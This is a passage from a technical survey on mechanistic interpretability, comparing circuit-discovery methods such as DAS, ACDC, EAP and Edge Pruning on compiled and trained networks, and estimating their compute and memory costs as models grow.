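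Rotations can also produce false matches. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could score above chance on random networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large layer has many random directions to choose from. It helps to run the same search on a model with random weights and to test the result on a changed task, as Wu and colleagues did. Testing on new prompts of the same kind isn't enough, since Sutter and colleagues' maps also worked on pairs held out from training.

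The negative result also has limits. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training can find it from a limited number of examples. In practice, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object, probably because they were too small.

### How well the methods find known quantities

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares several ways of choosing which coordinates to swap. DAS trains the directions, while the other methods train a mask over a fixed set of coordinates. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The baseline swaps the entire activation vector.

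The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on three quantities: the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question, the continent of a city, and whether a two-digit sum carries a one. Each cell shows the interchange accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the answer | Continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
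| DAS | 74% (84%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask on neurons | 69% (82%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask on principal components | 72% (83%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 55% (67%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole vector | 47% (72%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS did best overall, as expected, because only it uses the hypothesis to construct its directions. The autoencoder features were no better than neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful features. DAS's lead over a mask on neurons was often small in the best layer, so its rotation seems most useful when the researcher doesn't know which layer to search.

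Every method had difficulty matching the carried one to the network's activations. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than ten, so the algorithm carries a one and returns 42. If we swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the algorithm returns 32. After such swaps, Llama-3.1's output matched the algorithm's only part of the time, and the output of a smaller model, Gemma-2, matched no better than chance.

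Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a way that a linear method can't find. A more flexible map might raise the score, but by Sutter and colleagues' argument, the higher score would be weaker evidence that the models use a carry.

If the models don't use a carry, the researcher needs another hypothesis. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests five possible stages of a three-number sum in each layer of GPT-2 small: no numbers added yet, one of the three pairs added, or all three added. It then combines algorithms when each fits only partly. The researcher still has to list the candidates, which is easy for a sum of three numbers but would be much harder for most of what a language model does.

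## Tests on networks whose circuit is known

If someone had built a carry into Llama-3.1, the low scores on the carried one would have to mean that the methods had missed it. Researchers get networks with a known circuit by compiling a program into weights or by training a network to follow a chosen circuit. They also study networks trained on tasks simple enough that a person can work out the whole method by hand, but those give a less certain answer to check against.

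### From a program to weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation picks out certain positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

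is_x = (tokens == "x")

previous = select(indices, indices, <=)

fraction = aggregate(previous, is_x)

For the text "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
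2. It lists the values each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are fixed.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream.
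6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has two layers and a residual stream of 14 coordinates. Twelve coordinates describe the input, including the token and its position. The first layer's MLP reads the token and writes is_x to the thirteenth. The second layer's attention head compares positions through its queries and keys, so it attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. It uses is_x as its value, so its output is the required fraction, which it writes to the last coordinate. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing, and exist only because every layer must have both.

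### Why compiled weights are too tidy

In the first section's example of three features in two neurons, setting one neuron to zero disturbed all three features. In a compiled network, setting the is_x coordinate to zero removes only is_x. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the variables have to stay separate because RASP uses categories and all-or-nothing attention. Most of the weights and activations are also zero, and the network has no layer normalisation. A search that succeeds here can follow connections, but it hasn't had to separate computations that share neurons.

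Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single compression matrix and froze everything else. The loss penalised both wrong outputs and any difference from the original network's output at each layer. The fraction network still worked well with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is identical. The original network stored each number's target position as a list with a single 1, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for third place. The compressed network seemed to store the position as one number. So even this restricted training changed the method, and the program was no longer an exact description of the network.

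### Scoring the edges a search finds

When the circuit is known, researchers can score a search by the edges it returns. The true-positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the search found. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Loosening the search's threshold raises both rates, and plotting one against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. The comparison of ACDC with subnetwork probing in the second section used this score.

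A high AUC can be misleading when the circuit is a small part of the graph. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and the circuit has 20. A search ranks 50 wrong edges first, then the 20 right ones, then the rest. Each right edge ranks above 930 of the 980 wrong ones, so the AUC is 0.95. But if we keep the top 20 edges, all of them are wrong.

### The reference depends on the ablation

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled networks, the fraction network and one that reverses a list. ACDC scored poorly when it replaced activations along edges with those from a corrupted input, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold when it replaced them with zeros. This is surprising at first, because using zeros is usually less trustworthy.

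*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains the result for the fraction network. The attention head depends on the positions of the tokens, which it receives along an edge from the input. This position information is the same for every text, so an interchange, which replaces the edge's activation with one from another text, has no effect. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, and the head fails.

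We can see what this does to the score in a simplified graph with four nodes: the input, the first-layer MLP, the head and the output. It has six possible edges. With zeros, four of them matter:

- input to MLP
- MLP to head
- input to head
- head to output

With interchanges, only three edges matter, because the edge from the input to the head does not. A search that uses interchanges ranks those three first and the other three equal last. If the reference contains only the first three, the AUC is 1. If it also contains the edge from the input to the head, the search finds three of the four edges without including a wrong one, but it can add the fourth only by including every wrong edge too. Conmy and colleagues score such gaps pessimistically, which makes the AUC 0.75.

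Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference for searches based on interchanges. When Miller and colleagues switched to the reference that fits interchanges, ACDC, subnetwork probing and a method that ranks edges by their gradients all recovered both circuits perfectly. They also changed the last two methods to score edges directly instead of inferring them from nodes, so their test differed from the earlier one in more than the reference.

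The fraction network's program is available, so researchers know what the network does. The disagreement is about whether supplying the positions counts as part of the task. Researchers have to decide this before they call an edge a mistake.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

The sorting network shows that training can replace a method someone built into the network. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by building on interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until its parts behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm.

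Ordinary interchange training can miss unwanted effects from other nodes, which they illustrate with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three nodes. Suppose the first node gives 3x + 2, the second adds x and the third subtracts x. For x = 1 the output is 5. If we give the first node its value from x = 4, the output becomes 14, as the algorithm requires. But doing the same to the second node changes the output from 5 to 8, although this node should have no role. Ordinary interchange training misses this error because it never swaps the second or third node.

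Strict interchange intervention training swaps those nodes too. It works as follows:

1. Compile a RASP program with Tracr.
2. Create a new transformer with the same number of layers but up to four heads in each, so that some heads are spare.
3. Match each compiled head to a random head in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled MLP block to the MLP block in that layer.
4. Swap a matched part in both networks, using the same pair of inputs, and train the new network to give the compiled network's answer.
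5. Swap a part of the new network that has no match, and train the network to keep its original answer.
6. Run the new network without any swap and train it to give the right answer.

In the notation of the previous section, the loss is

E( N(x | L ← L(x′)), A(x | S ← S(x′)) ) + w · E( N(x | U ← U(x′)), A(x) ) + E( N(x), A(x) ).

N is the new network and A is the compiled one. L is the part matched to the variable S, U is a part with no match, and E is the error between two answers. The weight w is between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continues until both kinds of swap give the right answer on every validation input.

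The benchmark has 86 of these networks. Of these, 85 follow a compiled program and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, whereas a compiled network's weights are mostly zero.

The spare parts can still affect the network's output, because the second term of the loss only stops them from passing on anything that varies between inputs. Suppose a spare head always writes 2 and a later layer relies on that 2. Replacing the head's output with its value on another input, or with its mean, changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the network. Gupta and colleagues tried all three ablations and found that ablating the spare parts had an effect only when their outputs were set to zero. They say this may mean that the intended circuits are not entirely true, although it also fits the common view that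 zero ablation is unreliable.

### How the searches scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically reliable difference between them. Subnetwork probing came close behind when it masked edges, but did clearly worse than ACDC when it masked nodes. Plain EAP did poorly.

The way they made the networks may partly explain this ranking. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained every network until it made no mistakes. When a network already assigns almost all the probability to one answer, a small change hardly affects its output. This would hurt mask training and EAP, but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. EAP-IG would suffer less than EAP, as it did in the second section's example of a flat slope.

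Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison on a different selection of networks in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, and EAP did much better. Its median AUC was 0.96 but its mean was 0.90, so it must have done badly on a few networks. They also used separate validation networks to choose how to turn each method's scores into a circuit. A method's ranking can therefore depend on which small networks the test includes and how carefully the method is tuned.

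Tan and colleagues also found that the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Of its 84 usable program-based cases, 48 have the same circuit as one of eight others under the benchmark's scoring rules, and another has a defective network. They tried to add 30 new programs from another collection, but one took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Training is still an unreliable way to install a chosen circuit, even for short programs.

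### Training a localiser

ACDC, EAP and mask training start from scratch on every network. Tan and colleagues instead trained a second network, a localiser, to recognise circuit edges from many solved examples. For each edge, the localiser receives the source's activations on the prompt and the prompt's twin, the resulting signals along the edge, and the gradients at both ends. It is a graph neural network, so it combines information from connected edges before scoring them.

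This exchange can matter when one edge backs up another, a case that EAP can miss because it scores each edge separately.

The localiser was trained on 25 networks and tested on 16 others. No test network's program or circuit matched that of a training network. The table gives medians over the 16 test networks. Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the search returned. For both measures, each search could return at most as many edges as the true circuit has.

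| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Trained localiser | 0.945 | 53% | 46% |
| Mask on edges | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
| Mask on nodes | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

The AUC column uses every possible threshold, and the version of the localiser chosen by validation for it differs slightly from the one used for the other columns. On the researchers' main measure, which uses only ten circuit sizes, the localiser came closer to the top, with a median AUC of 0.946. When they stopped the edges from exchanging information, the median AUC fell to 0.926, and precision fell much further, from 53% to 38%.

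So the localiser learns something that carries over to new circuits, but it does not beat the best existing methods. It also saves little computation compared with EAP, because it needs about as many runs of the network being studied.

The precision column shows that every method includes many wrong edges, even though each network performs only one task and has at most 1,520 edges. The best search, when limited to the size of the true circuit, gets more than a quarter of its edges wrong on the median network.

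Tan and colleagues also measured how closely each method's circuits matched the full network's behaviour over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is a perfect match. Edge masks scored 0.047, almost as good as ACDC's 0.043, while the localiser scored 0.179. Yet the localiser had the higher AUC, 0.945 against 0.855 for the edge masks. A mask trained to preserve the output can evidently succeed without finding the edges that are in the circuit. This is the same problem of small, accurate circuits that the network does not use, but here the true circuit is known, so the mask can be checked against it.

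### Recovering the program

A decompiler is meant to recover the whole program, not just the edges. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled a large set of RASP programs into transformers and trained a model to recover the code from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. More than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, including many that did not match exactly.

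They attribute this success to the simple form of the compiled weights. An ordinary network could store is_x in any direction and mix it with other variables, so the decompiler's training would not prepare it for such weights.

Another approach is to train a network that is easy to decompile. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and others constrained a transformer during training so that they could convert the finished network into a readable program. Tan and colleagues also cite recent work by Huang and others, who start from small transformers trained without such constraints. They rewrite each one as a RASP program, then use causal interventions to find a short part of the program that is enough for the task. This worked on some algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

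### One task, several algorithms

Researchers sometimes hope that if a task is simple enough, an ordinarily trained network has only one sensible way to do it. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (three hours after 10 is 1), looked like such a case.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit that Nanda and others had reverse-engineered for modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a number p. The network places the numbers around a circle. It embeds each number a as (cos wa, sin wa), where wa is the number's angle, w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. These sines and cosines are the waves used in Fourier analysis. On a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees.

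The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B.

For 10 and 3 this gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. An attention head can do the multiplication because it multiplies each value by a weight that itself depends on the tokens.

Zhong and colleagues then trained a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same constant, which leaves it able only to add the two embeddings. It still learned the task, using what they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees from the centre. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. The network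 can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and an MLP block can easily compute absolute values.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) ).

The extra factor is a weakness of the pizza algorithm. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. For example, the pair 1 and 7 has a different sum from the pair 2 and 8, but the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

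This weakness also gives a way to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 and reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. This network answered correctly 33% of the time with one circle and 91% of the time with three. A standard transformer reduced to three circles answered correctly every time, and its scores did not depend on a − b in the way the pizza formula predicts.

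Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different amounts of attention, from constant to normal. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some seemed to use both algorithms at once. In others, the embeddings did not form circles. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left the non-circular methods for later study.

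All these networks learned the same function, and those in the clock and pizza comparison all had perfect accuracy. A researcher who scored a search against the clock circuit would therefore mark correct edges as mistakes whenever the network had learned a different circuit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Nanda and others divided training on this task into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A network whose training stops before cleanup may still get some answers from memory.

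According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), researchers in 2021 compared the attention patterns in RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

### From small networks to ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their benchmark resembles ordinary training by running ACDC on three networks for each of 11 tasks: a compiled network, one from their benchmark and one trained only on correct answers. They ablated whatever ACDC rejected and recorded the accuracy at a range of thresholds. The benchmark networks tracked the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks more closely than the compiled networks did. This supports using the benchmark to predict how ACDC behaves on small networks that perform a single task. The trained localiser gives a little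 evidence about scale, because it was trained on graphs of at most 262 edges and tested on graphs of up to 1,520, though GPT-2 small has about 32,000.

The rankings do not carry over well to GPT-2 small. In Seth and colleagues' comparison on IOI, EAP did far better than ACDC, almost the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' result. The benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a method for a language model, but Seth and colleagues' result doesn't show that it is wrong, because their comparison put ACDC at a disadvantage. Parameter decomposition also did worse on a language model. It recovered the features of toy superposition networks almost exactly but left a small language model open to damaging ablations.

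One likely reason is that the benchmark networks lack much of what makes circuits hard to find. Each network does a single task, so there is little need for computations to share neurons. The benchmark matches whole heads and MLP blocks, so it can't test a search for single neurons or directions. The strict training also removes backup heads like those GPT-2 small has for the name task, because any spare head that could affect the answer adds to the loss. Researchers can add such difficulties on purpose, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did with their network that copies a number in two ways, but this tests only the difficulties they have thought of.

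Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method, not full validation. Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a method which fails on their networks will not give faithful circuits in the largest language models. That claim is less certain, since a method might fail on their networks only because the gradients are unusually small. We would need to know why a method failed before ruling it out for other networks.

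Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits at once, and matching variables to directions inside an attention head rather than to whole heads. The circuits would then have to share parts, as they do in a language model, but researchers would still know the correct circuits.

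## Compute and memory as models grow

GPT-2 small already has far more edges than the benchmark networks, and a language model with 13 billion parameters has nearly four million. Some methods run the model separately for every edge. Others handle all the edges together but need much more memory.

### Counting the edges

Bhaskar and colleagues count edges using the convention of Conmy and colleagues. Each attention head has three inputs, for its query, key and value, and each input has its own incoming edges. An MLP block has one input, and so does the final output. Every input can receive an edge from the embedding and from each head and MLP block before it.

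Take a model with L layers of H heads, and number the layers from 0. The heads in layer l can read from

s = 1 + l · (H + 1)

parts: the embedding, plus H heads and one MLP block from each earlier layer. That makes 3H · s edges into the layer's heads. The MLP block can also read from the heads in its own layer, so it has s + H incoming edges. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the sum is:

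| Layer | Earlier parts (s) | Edges into heads | Edges into the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 13 |
| 1 | 14 | 504 | 26 |
| 2 | 27 | 972 | 39 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 11 | 144 | 5,184 | 156 |
| All 12 layers | 870 | 31,320 | 1,014 |

Each layer adds 481 more edges than the one before it. The final output reads from 157 parts, so the total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. The same sum for larger models gives:

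| Layers × heads per layer | Heads in total | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 (GPT-2 small) | 144 | 32,491 |
| 32 × 32 (Llama-7B) | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |
| 40 × 40 (CodeLlama-13B) | 1,600 | 3,877,661 |
| 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 39,667,961 |

Bhaskar and colleagues list 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. This is 4,841 fewer than the full count. Exactly 4,841 edges leave the embedding, so they probably left those out.

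Nearly all the edges lead into heads. Each of n heads has three inputs, and on average about half of the heads come before it, so the number of edges is roughly 3 · n · n/2, or 1.5n². Doubling the number of heads therefore roughly quadruples the number of edges. From GPT-2 small to CodeLlama-13B, the number of heads grows 11-fold and the number of edges 119-fold. The number of parameters grows by a similar factor, about 110.

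### Neurons and single weights

Finer nodes make the graph much larger. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If every neuron can feed every neuron in a later block, each pair of blocks has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, edges. The 12 blocks form 66 pairs, so there are about 620 million edges between MLP neurons alone. A mask on neurons instead of edges needs only 36,864 gates, one per neuron.

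A graph with one edge per weight, like Gao and colleagues', is smaller than this. Each MLP weight connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream instead of to every later neuron, so the number of edges grows in proportion to the model's size. GPT-2 small has about 124.5 million weights. If only 1 in 1,000 were nonzero, about 124,500 edges would be left.

### One run per edge

ACDC, the greedy search, doesn't need gradients, but it has to store the corrupted prompts' activations. It tests each edge once, with one run of the model, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of edges. Haider and colleagues say the compute grows with the square of the number of edges, which would be right if the search started over after each removal.

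Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU and removing about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

We can use the first number to estimate how long ACDC would take on CodeLlama-13B. There are 119 times as many edges to test, and each run takes about 110 times as much computation, so the search would take about 13,000 times as long, or nearly eight years on one GPU.

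EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many edges there are. Seth and colleagues report that EAP-GP, a variant that adapts the points at which it measures the slope, takes about twice as long as EAP-IG with the same number of points. Attribution can also score single neurons without scoring every pair of them. By default, Seth and colleagues' software treats the residual-stream coordinates that an MLP block reads and writes as the neurons. Scoring the neurons inside the block is a separate option and typically involves four times as many units.

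Edge Pruning takes about the same time for any number of prompts because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. With 100,000 prompts, it was faster than EAP and found a circuit whose output was much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.20 compared with 3.78 for EAP.

### What an edge mask has to store

Edge Pruning needs extra memory to keep a list of the outputs from earlier parts of the model. By the last layer, the list for one token contains 157 vectors in GPT-2 small and 1,641 in CodeLlama-13B. The corrupted prompt needs a second list of the same length. Training also stores a number for every edge.

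For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs and 600 GB of system memory. If these GPUs had 80 GB each, like the one in their GPT-2 experiments, their combined memory was about 2,560 GB. The model's weights take up only about 26 GB at two bytes each. Each run took about 35 hours and processed one prompt at a time for 6,000 steps. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True".

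Finding one circuit with Edge Pruning in a model 110 times as large as GPT-2 took about 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with 45 minutes on one GPU for a typical GPT-2 run. The GPT-2 run also processed more prompts (96,000), so GPU time per prompt rose about 24,000-fold. Some of this increase is probably overhead, since processing one prompt at a time doesn't keep a GPU busy and the larger run's 32 GPUs have to exchange data. But the GPU time Edge Pruning needs clearly grows much faster than the model does.

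### Masks on nodes

Haider and colleagues avoid the long lists by putting gates on nodes. Their mask for GPT-2 small has 55,465 trained numbers, nearly all of them for single neurons and channels. They compared the time and peak memory of four methods on this model:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
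| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB |

Node pruning used roughly 3 to 11 times less memory than the other methods. EAP's memory use is so high because Haider and colleagues' version loaded all the prompts as a single batch. Smaller batches would use less memory, since the scores from separate batches can be added up. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues published, so they may not be new measurements.

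Haider and colleagues also ran node pruning on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. They didn't run any other method on this model, so their measured memory savings are only for GPT-2. Their method keeps two copies of the model in memory, one intact and one with gates. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 32 GB at two bytes per weight, so a much larger model would not fit on that GPU. But both copies have the same frozen weights, so in principle they could share a single set in memory.

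A node mask can also reduce the resources needed for a later search for edges. On the name task, Haider and colleagues ran edge pruning only on the nodes that had survived in GPT-2 small. This took 1.3 GB on top of the 6.3 GB and raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, but accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. Gu and colleagues' hybrid saves time similarly, by shortlisting edges with EAP.

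Methods that start from a hypothesised algorithm need even less compute. Davies and colleagues needed only 1,640 gates for LLaMA-13B because they masked whole heads and MLP blocks. DAS trains one rotation at one layer, so its compute doesn't depend on the number of edges, but the researcher may have to repeat the training for many layers and token positions.

### Decompositions and sparse models

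Full parameter decomposition trains more numbers than the model contains. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but 1,500 rank-1 subcomponents contain three million numbers. VPD also trains an even larger network to predict causal importance. Training stores a gradient for each of these numbers, and an optimiser such as AdamW also stores two running averages for each.

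VPD also makes several passes through the model for each batch. It runs the original model, then the model with random masks, and then adjusts the adversary's masks three times, with a forward and a backward pass each time. Targeted decomposition needs fewer subcomponents and took about 7% of the computation for CSS, but every step still runs the whole model.

Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a comparable dense model. It saves no memory because it also updates the weights that are zero. Bridges add further runs. Gao and colleagues' four-layer models have eight bridges, each with one mixed run in each direction, for a total of 16 mixed runs per batch. A 40-layer model would have 80 bridges and need 160 mixed runs per batch, each through ten times as many layers.

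### A claim about 70 billion parameters

In January 2026, Uddin, Alam and Pasha claimed in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* to have extracted circuits from much larger models. Their method trains a transcoder for each layer and uses its features as nodes. It uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the next layer's features, then groups related features into clusters. A second network predicts which clusters belong to the circuit, and ablations test the result.

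The paper reports results for models from GPT-2 small to Llama-70B. The main score is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, and the paper calls a circuit sufficient if this is above 0.9. For addition modulo 113, the results were:

| Model | Features in the circuit | Edges | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49 | 341 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 0.91 |
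| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 2,534 | 0.89 |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 0.82 |

None of the circuits from models with 2.8 billion parameters or more met the paper's own standard, either on these sums or on the language tasks. The paper also does not report the full models' accuracy, so a circuit that keeps 97% of it may still get most of the sums wrong.

The circuits contain only MLP features, so they can't show how attention moves information between tokens. The transcoders also leave 15% to 20% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

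Other figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives the time for Llama-70B as 28,400 seconds in one place and 28.4 hours (about 102,000 seconds) in another. It also reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small took four hours. But the transcoders for this model have more than 70,000 features, and even 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets, so the search can't have tested every subset.

The paper gives a memory figure of 320 GB for Llama-70B. As described, the method also trains a map from each layer's 65,536 features to the next layer's, and each map contains about 4.3 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, the 79 maps between neighbouring layers would take about 680 GB, so the 320 GB figure must either exclude them or include only those loaded at one time. The paper does not specify the hardware.

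Uddin and colleagues say their search takes on the order of n² log n steps for n features, compared with 2ⁿ for testing every subset. But a greedy search over the edges takes at most about n² tests, so their search is not an improvement over existing methods. Their proof leaves out the cost of clustering and doesn't show that the search finds the smallest circuit.

The paper also says that ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B, although Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a Pythia model of that size. It describes earlier work as limited to models below one billion parameters, but Bhaskar and colleagues had already reached 13 billion. The code is available only on request, so the results for large models are best treated as unconfirmed.

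### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Some questions about circuits are intractable in the worst case. On some networks, the time every known algorithm needs grows so quickly with network size that even much faster computers would not put the answers within reach. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, addresses this subject. It is one of several works on the hardness of explaining models cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Two made-up networks show where the difficulty comes from.

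Suppose a network answers a prompt correctly whenever at least one of its remaining neurons is active. The smallest circuit that works on every prompt is then the smallest group of neurons with at least one active on each prompt. Finding it is the set cover problem, a standard example of intractability. Greedy deletion can miss the smallest circuit even in a tiny case. If neuron A is active on prompts 1, 2 and 3, and neurons B, C and D are each active on a different one of them, A alone is enough. But a search that tests A first will delete it, because the other three neurons are enough without it, and will then have to keep all three.

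Checking that a circuit matches the network on every possible input is also intractable. A network can represent any logical formula with yes-or-no inputs, giving 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. A proposed circuit that always gives 0 matches this network on every input only if no combination of inputs makes the formula true. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method avoids an exponential search in every case.

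More modest questions are easy to answer. Checking a circuit on a fixed list of prompts takes one run per prompt. Finding a circuit that breaks if any single part is removed takes at most about n² tests for n parts. That circuit may still be much larger than the smallest one, as in the example with A.

Worst-case results also don't show how hard the problem is for a typical trained network. If each prompt in the set cover example activated only one neuron, every active neuron would be necessary and there would be nothing to search for. The problem becomes hard when many neurons overlap in complicated ways. Trained networks have overlapping parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but these overlaps may be much simpler than in the hardest cases. Researchers can also accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one.

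Fast methods such as Edge Pruning are consistent with the worst-case results. They return a circuit quickly because they don't guarantee that it is the smallest one or that it works on untested inputs.

### The largest models so far

The table gives the largest model for each method in the studies described so far, so other researchers may have gone further.

| Method | Largest model | Grain of the result |
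|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | Pythia-1.4b | Edges between heads and MLP blocks |
| Attribution (EAP and variants) | Several billion parameters, according to Seth and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLP blocks, or scores for single neurons |
| Edge masks | CodeLlama-13B | Edges between heads and MLP blocks |
| Node masks at several levels | Llama 3.1-8B | Blocks, heads and single neurons, without edges |
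| Node masks trained on swaps | LLaMA-13B | Whole heads and MLP blocks, without edges |
| Trained rotations (DAS) | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Directions in one layer |
| Full parameter decomposition (VPD) | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | Rank-1 pieces of weight matrices |
| Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) | 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small | Rank-1 pieces of weight matrices |
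| Sparse weight decomposition | All 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B | Units with few connections |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Single weights |
| Bridges from a sparse model | Four-layer dense model | Directions in the dense model's activations |
| Hierarchical attribution | Llama-70B reported; Pythia-1.4B by the paper's own standard | Transcoder features in MLP layers |

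## Circuit size and evidence in large dense models

Faster hardware would let these methods run on larger models, but the circuits they return would be no easier to read or check. A circuit of whole attention heads can be small without showing what each head does, while a circuit of neurons may have thousands of nodes. Ordinary large models also have no known circuit to compare the result with.

### Features as nodes

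Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for nodes that are both fine and few. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε.

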